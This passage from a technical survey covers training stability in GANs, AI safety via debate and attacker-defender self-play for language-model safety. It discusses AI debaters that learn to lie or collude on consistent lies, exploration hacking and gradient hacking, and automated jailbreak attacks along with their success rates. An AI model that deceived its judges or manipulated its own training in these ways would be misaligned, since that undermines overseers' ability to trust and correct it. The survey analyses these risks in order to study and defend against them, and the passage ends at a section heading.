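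The main experiment used points in the plane drawn from 16 Gaussian clusters in a four-by-four grid. Both networks had six layers of 384 neurons. Under ordinary simultaneous descent, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later switched between them, which Letcher and colleagues compare to the cycles of the xy game. With the adjustment, the generator learned all 16 clusters within 8,000 iterations, and it learned them slightly faster when the sign rule was on.

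In another experiment, the data came from a single Gaussian in 75 dimensions with a variance of 1 in every direction. An ordinary GAN reproduced the variance in roughly one direction and almost none of it in the other 74. The adjusted GAN produced variances between 0.6 and 1.5 in all 75 directions.

This is modest evidence. Both tasks are synthetic, and the researchers picked the learning rates for the 16 clusters by looking at the results. Consensus optimisation, an earlier method from *The Numerics of GANs* that adds a multiple of Jᵀξ instead of Aᵀξ, did about as well on the clusters. Letcher and colleagues object that consensus optimisation can converge to a maximum even when all players share one loss.

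### What made training unstable

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, argued that GAN training fails because of the finite steps, not the rotation. With some damping, rotation doesn't slow convergence along the continuous path, and they argued that GANs always have some damping because part of the discriminator's loss involves real samples but not the generator. Training should then succeed if each step follows the continuous path closely enough.

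They tested this with Runge-Kutta methods, standard numerical solvers that evaluate the gradients at several trial points before each step. They also penalised the discriminator for the squared length of the generator's gradient. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for one architecture, measured by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Euler's method is the same as simultaneous gradient descent.

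| Update method | Penalty weight | Best FID during training | FID at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.01 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Second-order Runge-Kutta | 0.01 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 0.01 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 0.001 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| Adam | 0.1 | 17.9 | 21.9 |

A better solver improved the best score by less than 2 points, while a tenfold weaker penalty worsened it by more than 7. Qin and colleagues argue that the penalty helps by reducing numerical error, which grows with the gradient. But the penalty also adds damping. In the xy game, player 1's gradient is y, so penalising its square adds a multiple of y² to player 2's loss, which enlarges the potential part. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations.

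The last column matters more for anyone who deploys the model from the end of training. With Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales gradients, quality peaked and then declined, while the Runge-Kutta runs stayed near their best. Combining Adam with Runge-Kutta brought the decline back, so accurate steps did not prevent it when Adam rescaled the gradients.

In *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that finite steps make each player in a zero-sum game with simultaneous updates behave as if its loss contained an extra term that rewards increasing the other player's gradient. In the xy game with step size η, this term is −ηx²/4 for player 1 and −ηy²/4 for player 2, which accounts for the outward spiral.

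In the xy game, symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = η/2 cancels exactly these terms, so each step is identical to a step of second-order Runge-Kutta. A larger λ, such as the value of 1 that Letcher and colleagues used, also adds damping. The adjustment's success on the Gaussian tasks is therefore compatible with either diagnosis.

Rosca and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, cancelling the extra terms introduced by finite steps let plain simultaneous descent match Adam's peak score, though results varied more between runs. Symplectic gradient adjustment was sensitive to its coefficient. With the non-saturating loss, switching between simultaneous and alternating updates made little difference, so the effect of finite steps depends on the loss.

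More recent work points to a third cause, exploding discriminator gradients. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained GANs on a dataset with 1,000 distinct types of image, penalising the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to its input. When they applied the penalty only on real images, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded and training diverged early at every penalty weight they tried between 0.1 and 100. When they applied it on both real and generated images, training was stable, and with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one, the generator produced all 1,000 types.

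The eigenvalue test did not predict this failure. Huang and colleagues prove that either penalty alone guarantees convergence from points near the equilibrium, but training starts far from it. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) likewise links better GAN results to paths that avoid regions with steep gradients, although it describes cycling as common in GAN training.

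Practitioners do not seem to have needed dedicated corrections for rotation. Huang and colleagues used neither symplectic adjustment nor a higher-order solver, and their simplified network still beat StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN, on photographs of faces (FID 2.75 against 3.78). But their recipe does include damping from the penalty on real data, which in the Dirac-GAN adds a multiple of φ² to the discriminator's loss and turns the circle into an inward spiral. They also avoided momentum, which can worsen the dynamics, and kept StyleGAN2's running average of the weights, which can smooth out small orbits.

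Rotation did occur in GAN training, but ordinary damping controlled it well enough, and the worst failures probably began far from any resting point. Researchers are still studying corrections designed specifically for rotation. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) develops a variant of symplectic adjustment for GANs, and *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) uses oscillation frequencies to choose training settings.

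### What carries over to language models

The mathematics of the Jacobian applies to any differentiable game, including one between language models. Researchers can also apply an easy check from the GAN experiments to any such game by continuing a run past its best score to see whether quality holds.

The corrections transfer less easily to language models. An image is a continuous function of the generator's parameters, so the discriminator's gradient can flow back through it. A language model samples discrete words, which gradients can't flow through, so reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from the scores of sampled responses. Letcher and colleagues note that second-order terms such as Aᵀξ are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning. Because the reward model's gradient doesn't reach the policy, a steep slope in the reward model can't directly make the policy's gradient explode,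 as a steep slope in the discriminator can for a GAN's generator. A reward model can still give badly wrong scores to responses unlike those it trained on.

A KL penalty also damps rotation, but it generally shifts the point where training settles. The penalties of Qin, Huang and their colleagues are zero at the intended equilibrium, so they don't move it.

Training length also differs. Qin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for a million updates from a random start, whereas fine-tuning starts with a capable model and usually takes far fewer. If a full rotation took 100,000 updates, a million updates would complete ten rotations, but a fine-tuning run of 1,000 would cover less than four degrees. On a plot, that would look like steady movement in one direction.

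## Debate between AI models

Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI models argue in front of a judge, so that the judge can supervise answers that are too hard to check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It trains two learners against each other, as a GAN does, but it also has a safety argument, which depends on training reaching an equilibrium.

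The basic protocol has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. Each debater's reward is its chance of winning, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument, not everything that bears on the choice. After training, a developer can use a debater's opening answer without running the debate.

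Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In an idealised version, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. Irving and colleagues proved that perfectly played debates would let such a judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That class is thought to be far larger than what the judge could solve alone.

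### An honest equilibrium and a way to reach it

This theorem applies to perfect play, not to training. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and, separately, that some form of gradient descent would find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. They knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge, and they described how it might fail. Both debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, after which one could go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but they noted that this is not guaranteed.

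Later work often moves quickly from the claim that a winning honest strategy exists to the claim that training will find it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved for certain protocols that the debater with the correct answer has an efficient strategy that earns it the larger expected payoff. They presented this as a reason to think that training by self-play is safe, but gradient descent may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) were more explicit about the need for convergence in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they wrote that the agent has to converge to a Nash equilibrium in which both copies try to be helpful.

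A small game shows how the cycle of honesty and lying could arise. Debater 1 lies with probability p, and debater 2 checks for lies with probability q. Debater 1 wins 1 point from debater 2 for an unchecked lie, loses 1 point for a checked one, and scores 0 for honesty. While p is above 0, debater 2 gains by checking more, and once q is above ½, debater 1 gains by lying less. As p then approaches 0, the effect of q on debater 2's score vanishes, so the reward no longer maintains the skill of checking. Noise or later training on other tasks could weaken that skill, and if q fell below ½, debater 1 would again gain by lying.

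The cycle can persist without noise if debater 2 is penalized slightly for unnecessary checks. Suppose it loses 0.2 points whenever it looks for lies in an honest argument. Complete honesty is then no longer an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, debater 1 lies in 1/11 of debates and debater 2 checks in 5/11 of them. Under exponential weights in continuous time, with both probabilities starting at 50 per cent, the rate of lying swings forever between about 50 per cent and 0.05 per cent, and averages 1/11, or about 9 per cent, over a full cycle.

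The first debate experiment could not have revealed a cycle, because the debaters did not learn. Irving and colleagues used the MNIST digits, with a judge that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the judge saw six pixels, its accuracy was 59.4 per cent if the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 per cent if the debaters chose them. The debaters chose each move by tree search, with 10,000 simulated continuations, so the experiment tested only whether honesty wins under strong play.

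### Guarantees about average play

Theorists have studied the second claim in terms of regret. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated debate as a repeated game in which each action is a whole argument. If an argument is n bits long, there are N = 2ⁿ actions, far too many to list, so they assumed that each player can call an oracle that returns the best response to the opponent's past play.

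Even with an exact oracle, no efficient algorithm can avoid regret on the order of √N in general. Adding random noise to the payoffs before computing the best response solves this problem. This rule, called follow-the-perturbed-leader, has regret on the order of √(T ln N) after T rounds. For arguments of 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds.

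*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that a small, unknown set of r actions gives higher rewards than all the others, whatever the opponent does. In a debate, these might be the arguments that are grammatical and relevant. The paper bounds swap regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by consistently replacing each action with some other action. The bound grows with √(T r³ log r), where T is the number of rounds, and does not depend on N, the total number of actions.

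Both results concern the empirical distribution of play, which is how often the players used each combination of arguments over the whole run, not the last iterate. In the lying game, the lying rate over the whole run would approach the equilibrium rate of 9 per cent even if the current debater were lying half the time. The difference is especially clear with follow-the-perturbed-leader, which plays one argument per round, so only the record of many rounds can look like a mixed strategy.

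Chen and colleagues' experiment does not fill this gap. They prompted GPT-3.5 to act as both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Adding noise to the judge's reported probabilities and sampling the debaters' arguments at random made the judge choose the correct answer more often (p = 0.045). They did not train any models, so the result concerns how to run a debate rather than where training ends up.

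### Prover-estimator debate

Even with ideal training, a debate can reward the wrong debater if neither side can find the flaw in a false argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that a factor exists, but neither can compute where it is, so the honest debater can't say which claim is false.

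Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) addressed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by giving the two players different jobs. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from this probability matches its answer.
2. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for which of them are true.
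3. The prover predicts whether the estimator's earlier probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. The protocol draws truth values for the subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities and works out what they imply for the main claim. The prover gains if the discrepancy goes in the direction it predicted, and loses if it goes the other way.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and the process repeats, with higher stakes at each level. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

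The estimator's payoff is always the negative of the prover's. The prover can gain only by identifying an error in the estimator's probabilities. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can assign each a 1/q probability of being false, and the prover has almost nothing to exploit.

The intended outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other, the follower, gives its best response. Here the prover leads. An honest prover can safely commit because its guarantee holds against any estimator. The estimator has to follow because its strategy in the proof is built from repeated calls to the prover, which must already be fixed.

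The main result assumes provability and stability. Provability means that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that a majority support it has ρ = 4. A proof with q steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = q, which makes long proofs unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The current version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

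If both assumptions hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where ε is now the chosen error tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers can train debaters with standard methods that converge to such equilibria. But no known method guarantees this convergence for neural networks.

They do offer a way to detect failure. Let d be the number of levels in the argument. An honest prover with a stable, provable argument can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Conversely, for every prover there is an estimator, not much more costly to run, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

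(share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that a larger estimator can reduce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can therefore read the success of training off the prover's payoff.

This works only if the actual estimator is close to the best one. If the players are cycling, the estimator may lag behind the prover, and a dishonest prover would then have a high payoff because the estimator misses its errors. A developer could check for this by freezing the prover, training the estimator further and seeing whether the prover's payoff falls. The upper bound holds for every prover, whether or not it is at an equilibrium, so a payoff that stayed high would be evidence about that saved model even if the training run had been cycling.

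The signal may be hard to measure. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest payoff is 1/256, or about 0.004. A fall in accuracy from 100 to 90 per cent lowers the bound by only 0.0004. Detecting that drop would require η to be smaller than 0.0004, and the size of the estimator in the proof grows with 1/η².

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against a near-best response. In the xy game, if player 2 learns r times as fast as player 1, the players still move in closed loops, only √r times as fast. But if player 2's loss is −xy + 0.05y², its best response to any x is y = 10x. When player 2 reaches this response before each of player 1's moves, x shrinks steadily towards zero. Extra updates therefore help if the estimator has a definite best response and gets close to it, but a speed advantage alone may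 not be enough.

### The convergence step in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They argue that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, that the agent is mostly correct in any such equilibrium, that its error rate will not drift during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

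The claim about training has three parts. First, an efficient pair of models at an approximate global equilibrium must exist, which a proof could establish. Second, training must have reached a local equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing slightly. Third, this local equilibrium must also be an approximate global one, where neither model could gain much even by changing a lot.

To argue that training has reached a local equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues would rely on diminishing returns from training and on outputs that look roughly reasonable. Neither would rule out a cycle. In the xy game, player 1's loss levels off four times in every lap, at its two peaks and two troughs. If a lap took much longer than the training run, the loss could look flat throughout.

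They acknowledge that their support for the step to a global equilibrium is incomplete. Algorithms can compute Stackelberg equilibria efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large for that. They suspect that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. They also name local minima and gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, but they don't name cycling. They list whether training reliably reaches equilibrium as an open question, and they don't think current techniques could make the argument strong.

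The GAN experiments are a reason to take this gap seriously. Berard and colleagues found that working image generators had settled at points that were not even local equilibria. GAN developers can accept that because they can judge the images by looking at them. Debate is meant for answers that people can't check directly, so a developer who learned that the equilibrium claim was false would have little other basis for trusting the answers.

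Cycling would also weaken the case for Buhl and colleagues' plan to keep training the agent during deployment so that the debate reward continues to hold down its error rate. The plan makes sense if training pulls the model back towards an honest equilibrium. If training instead moves the model in a cycle around that equilibrium, it would carry an honest model towards dishonesty.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

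So far we have treated the judge's standards as a fixed part of the game, but in practice the debaters also have to learn what convinces the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, a proposer suggests an answer, a responder argues against it, and both see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. The researchers measure success by the total number of wrong answers.

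One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible opening arguments. The first, decisive argument makes the judge give the correct verdict whatever the responder says. After the second, weak argument, the responder's reply alone determines the verdict. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and keeps them until it loses. If the responder always happens to give the reply that supports the proposer, there is a 1/4 probability that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument and never changes them. In that case training doesn't cycle and looks perfectly stable, but the proposer wins every debate with a wrong answer.

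Such a passive responder is optimal if the goal is to minimise its worst-case losses, because every responder loses all rounds against a proposer that already knows the decisive argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose that debaters minimise regret, which counts only the lost rounds that the responder could have won. In the same example, this leads to at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

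They also give a case where debaters that minimise worst-case regret are wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. In this case, the verdict on one special question reveals the correct answer, whatever anyone argues. The proposer in the proof ignores this information and keeps guessing at random. It still counts as optimal because other questions could force equally large regret on any proposer. But a proposer that remembered the first verdict would also be optimal and would make at most one mistake on the special question. The theorem therefore shows only that opposed debaters can fail to learn.

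Judging errors cause more mistakes in debate than label errors do in ordinary online learning, even when the debaters cooperate. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but that require a number of mistakes proportional to kd if the judge errs k times. The debaters have to find the one argument, out of 4d, that reveals the correct answer. An adversary reverses the first k verdicts that would reveal the answer, so the debaters have to try each argument more than k times before they can rule it out. With d = 10 and k = 100, they make about 1,000 mistakes or more on average. In ordinary online learning, where all but k of the labels the learner sees are correct, the number of mistakes is close to k when k is large.

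Cooperation also changes the dynamics of training. If both debaters have exactly the same reward, the setup is a potential game, so training cannot circle. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) comes closer to this by training two models jointly towards responses that are safe without refusing too much. Irving and colleagues had already considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but rejected the idea. Nobody can define honesty well enough in advance to reward it directly, so debaters with a shared reward might collude on consistent lies, since neither would have a reason to expose the other.

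### Experiments with trained models

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained through self-play. Buhl and colleagues count it among several studies in which debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. They add that the benefit had not so far extended to setups where the debaters had little or no extra information, and that most experiments used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple protocols.

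Higher judge accuracy is encouraging, but researchers can't tell from it whether the debaters' strategies have converged. To detect a cycle, they would have to compare saved versions of the debaters. If a late version beat its immediate predecessor but lost to a much older one, that would suggest the model had forgotten a defence, as in the cycle that Irving and colleagues described.

Prover-verifier training is closely related to debate. One model, the prover, writes answers, and another, the verifier, learns to check them. Kirchner and colleagues used such games in a 2024 study, cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, to make language models' outputs easier to follow. Because the verifier also learns, the standard the prover must meet keeps changing. Training the two in alternating rounds does not by itself prevent cycles. In Matching Pennies, if the players take turns training all the way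 to a best response, the one that trained last wins until the other switches to the opposite side of the coin, and this repeats forever. Training each verifier on answers from all earlier provers would make it respond to their average instead of only the latest one, so the difference between the average and the last iterate matters here too.

*DICE*, by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), makes a stronger claim about instability. They argue that "debate-style" dynamics can lead to regret that grows in proportion to time, because agents keep mixing between strategies defensively. However, their theorem assumes this persistent mixing and does not show that training produces it. If agents keep mixing and lose at least a fixed amount each time, their total loss must grow in proportion to time. They also use "debate" mainly for groups of agents that refine an answer together, rather than for a zero-sum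 contest before a judge.

Their remedy is an entropy term that rewards each agent for acting randomly. If this term is strong enough relative to the coupling between agents, it acts like the damping in the xy game, and training converges to the single equilibrium of the modified game. On reasoning and planning tasks, their two methods improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points. These gains support the methods but are not evidence that debate training cycles.

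### Changing arguments behind a fixed answer

Debaters could keep changing their arguments while the winning answer stays the same. Suppose the judge favours the correct answer with probability 0.8 on average, and the choice of arguments moves this up or down by 0.1, as in Matching Pennies. Both debaters would learn to give the correct answer, because no argument can make up for a wrong answer. Their styles of argument could still cycle as each debater adapts to the other.

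In the hidden games that Buzaglo and colleagues studied, actions in a hidden set always have higher payoffs than the rest, so play soon concentrates on them. The payoffs within the set are arbitrary and can put the players in pure conflict. If every action in the set gives the same answer, the answer settles even if the players keep switching among those actions.

How much this cycling matters depends on what the developer deploys. A system that returns only the answer would behave the same regardless of when training stopped. But if users also read the model's explanations, the stopping point would affect which considerations the model stresses and how it tries to persuade them. The answer also stays stable only while it keeps its advantage with the judge. If the cycle reached a stage where the opponent could no longer expose false claims, a wrong answer could start to win, and the answers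 would then change along with the arguments.

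## One model trained as both attacker and defender

In attacker-defender training, an attacker writes requests meant to get harmful answers from a defender, which learns to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. As in debate, the safety argument depends on the two learners reaching an equilibrium. Some versions use one set of weights for both roles, so updates for both roles change the same parameters.

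### How Self-RedTeam works

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called Self-RedTeam. Each exchange has four steps:

1. The model receives a harmful or harmless seed prompt, with an instruction to play the attacker. It rewrites the prompt to make it harder to judge, without changing its intent.
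2. The same model, now with the defender's instruction, answers the rewritten prompt. Each role can reason privately before it writes.
3. A separate classifier, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. The defender gains by giving harmless answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite of these rewards, plus a bonus for keeping the seed's intent.

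Half of the seed prompts go straight to the defender. After each batch, the algorithm computes each response's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected. It normalises the advantages separately for each role, which puts the attacker's and the defender's training signals on a similar scale. Liu and colleagues found this step particularly important for good performance. The algorithm also applies a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01).

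### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The theorem behind the method concerns a simplified game. The defender's reward r is −1 for any unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for any safe one, and the attacker's reward is −r. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt unsafely. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's reward to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must already hold it to −1 or lower. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything. Since it can gain by changing its strategy alone, the two are not at an equilibrium.

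This argument assumes that a refusal never earns less than zero and that the reward model is right, since a harmful answer that the classifier misses counts as safe. It also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its answers, so the argument bounds only the average reward on each prompt. If safe answers to some prompt earn 0.5, the defender could answer it unsafely a third of the time and still average zero, so the attacker would gain nothing by sending it. The guarantee still holds fully for prompts where no answer earns more than zero, because even rare unsafe answers would bring the average below zero.

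Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one.

### Results against fixed attacks

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The main baseline, defender-only training, used the same kind of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Some runs also included ordinary helpful answers, written by the original model, to preserve its general abilities. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak is a collection of disguised prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and AlpacaEval 2 tests how well a model follows instructions.

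| Training | Harmful answers to WildJailbreak attacks | Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with ordinary answers | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary answers | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play clearly beat training on fixed prompts here, but not on every test. On disguised attacks from HarmBench, another test set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.1 per cent after self-play and 15.9 per cent after defender-only training, with ordinary answers included. The seed prompts also came from WildJailbreak, although from a different part of it.

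These results also show that the finished models were not at the equilibrium in the theorem. During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers to its own attacker levelled off near 100 per cent. Yet the 14-billion-parameter model answered 37 per cent of the WildJailbreak attacks harmfully, and an attacker at equilibrium would have used prompts like these.

### What sharing weights does to rotation

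The effect of sharing weights on rotation can be calculated from the definitions. Let V(a, d) be the defender's expected reward when the attacker has weights a and the defender has weights d. Training changes d to raise V and a to lower it. In Self-RedTeam, a and d both equal θ, but each role's gradient runs only through its own responses. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), which describes an earlier method for training a model on a word game, makes this separation explicit by using a frozen copy of the model as the defender when computing the attacker's gradient.

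The combined update therefore moves θ in the direction V_d − V_a, where the subscripts stand for derivatives. As θ changes, it changes both a and d, so the derivative of the update is

(V_dd − V_aa) + (V_da − V_ad).

Here V_da is the derivative of V_d with respect to a, and V_ad is its transpose. The first bracket is symmetric and equals −S, and the second is antisymmetric and equals −A. The minus signs appear because J is the Jacobian of ξ, which points in the opposite direction to the update. The potential part therefore comes from the curvature of V in each role's own weights, and the rotational part comes from the interaction between the roles.

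To isolate the interaction, take V = aᵀMd, where M is a square matrix. Then V has no curvature in either role's own weights, and the update is (Mᵀ − M)θ. If M is symmetric, the update is zero everywhere. If M is antisymmetric, the update is −2Mθ, which is pure rotation. For any other M, only its antisymmetric part affects the update. If the two roles had separate weights, all of M would contribute to the rotation, so sharing weights can remove some or all of that rotation.

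With one weight per role and V = ad, this is the xy game, in which separate players circle the equilibrium. If both roles share a single weight θ, their updates cancel and θ never moves, even when it isn't at an equilibrium. At θ = 1, for example, the defender's reward is 1, but an attacker with its own weight could lower it to −1 by choosing a = −1. In general, shared weights stop moving wherever V_d equals V_a, whereas an equilibrium requires both to be zero (unless a player is at the edge of its allowed range). A run with shared weights can therefore converge to a point the theorem doesn't cover.

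Two weights are enough for rotation. If V = a₁d₂ − a₂d₁, the shared weights θ₁ and θ₂ circle the origin at constant speed. The reward is always θ₁θ₂ − θ₂θ₁ = 0, so a developer watching only the reward would not see that the weights were moving.

Separate normalisation weakens the cancellation. It multiplies the defender's and attacker's gradients by positive factors p and q, respectively. We can treat both as constant over a short stretch of training. For a symmetric M, the update becomes (p − q)Mθ. In the one-weight example, θ grows without limit if p is larger than q and shrinks to the equilibrium if q is larger. For an antisymmetric M, the update is still pure rotation, with speed proportional to p + q.

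*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another shared-weight method, which uses an adjustable number to balance the two roles' rewards. The paper says the zero-sum design stabilises self-play, but both examples above are zero-sum, and in one of them the weights circle forever. Neither example shows whether a real run will cycle, because in a language model V also has curvature and the KL penalty adds damping.

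### The self-consistency argument

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) argues that sharing weights between attacker and defender weakens the attacker. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes that defence more likely and that attack less likely, so the model learns to avoid attacks it can already handle. When an attack succeeds, the update reinforces it but also suppresses the weakness that let it through. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model settles into a stagnant middle ground, which they call self-consistency.

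Much of this would also happen with separate weights, since any attacker should drop attacks that fail. Sharing weights matters only if a change made for one role also affects the other.

Their gradient formula also does not follow from their stated objectives. They define the defender's objective J_D(θ) as the expected reward when θ plays both roles, and the attacker's objective J_A(θ) as the expected value of the negative reward. J_A is then −J_D, so the two gradients add up to zero at every θ. But the formula they give for the sum is the average of

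r · (∇log π(answer | prompt) − ∇log π(prompt)),

which is generally not zero. This is V_d − V_a, in which each role's gradient runs only through its own responses. The formula correctly describes Self-RedTeam's update, so the mistake is in the objectives.

The mistake affects the next step of the argument, where La Malfa and colleagues say that improving the defender also improves the attacker when the two gradients align. Under their stated objectives the gradients can't align, because they always point in exactly opposite directions. With the gradients that Self-RedTeam actually uses, a small joint step of size η changes the reward V(θ, θ) by about η(‖V_d‖² − ‖V_a‖²). The terms that depend on alignment cancel, so the reward rises whenever the defender's gradient is longer than the attacker's.

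La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, later measured how strongly the two gradients conflict. They had the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play both roles and, after each conversation, computed the update each role would make to the shared weights. A cosine of −1 between the two updates would mean they pointed in opposite directions. On harmful prompts the average cosine was −0.010, and the cosine was negative in 66 per cent of conversations. When the researchers removed the rewards and simply made each role's text more likely, the cosine became positive, at 0.059, so the opposing rewards cause the conflict.

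The conflict is systematic but very small, and averaging over a batch may remove it. In a batch, the attacker's update from one conversation is added to the defender's updates from all the others. The average cosine for these mismatched pairs was about +0.001. If the updates have similar lengths, the mismatched pairs outweigh the matched ones once a batch contains about a dozen conversations, and the two roles' total updates no longer oppose each other. The measurement used a model that had not gone through self-play, so it can't show where shared training would end up. It also doesn't measure rotation, which depends on how the gradients change as the weights move.

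### Separate adapters and cross-play

*The Attacker in the Mirror* proposes Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play as a remedy. This method freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. The adapters add about 1 to 3 per cent to the parameter count. The two roles no longer train any shared weights, so their updates can't interfere directly.

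Separating the two roles does not remove rotation, however, and can even bring it back. When V = ad, giving each role its own weight turns a motionless system into the circling xy game. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge in *Reflections and Fragments* that separate adapters don't guarantee convergence to an equilibrium.

*The Attacker in the Mirror* compares the two methods using cross-play, in which the attacker from one method faces the defender from the other. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-5.4.

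| Attacker | Defender | 3B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The attackers with separate adapters were clearly stronger, which fits the claim that sharing weights weakens the attacker. But Self-RedTeam also trains all of a model's weights, while the other method trains only small adapters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. At 3 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a usable request. Training a single adapter for both roles would isolate the effect of sharing.

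La Malfa and colleagues also found the Self-RedTeam defender much weaker than its developers, Liu and colleagues, had. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 73 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks harmfully in La Malfa's tests and 49 per cent in Liu's, although both teams found rates close to 90 per cent for the original model. Even so, the separate adapters did better on WildJailbreak only at 3 billion parameters and did slightly worse at 7 and 14 billion.

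Some adapter runs also collapsed. One 7-billion-parameter model complied with 90 per cent of harmless requests after 50 training steps but only 3 per cent after 100. The result depended heavily on when training stopped, but the cause was a breakdown rather than a cycle.

Other developers have separated the roles too. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two models whose rewards need not sum to zero. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacker against a varied set of defenders and described the training as stable.

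### From blanket refusal to safe helpfulness

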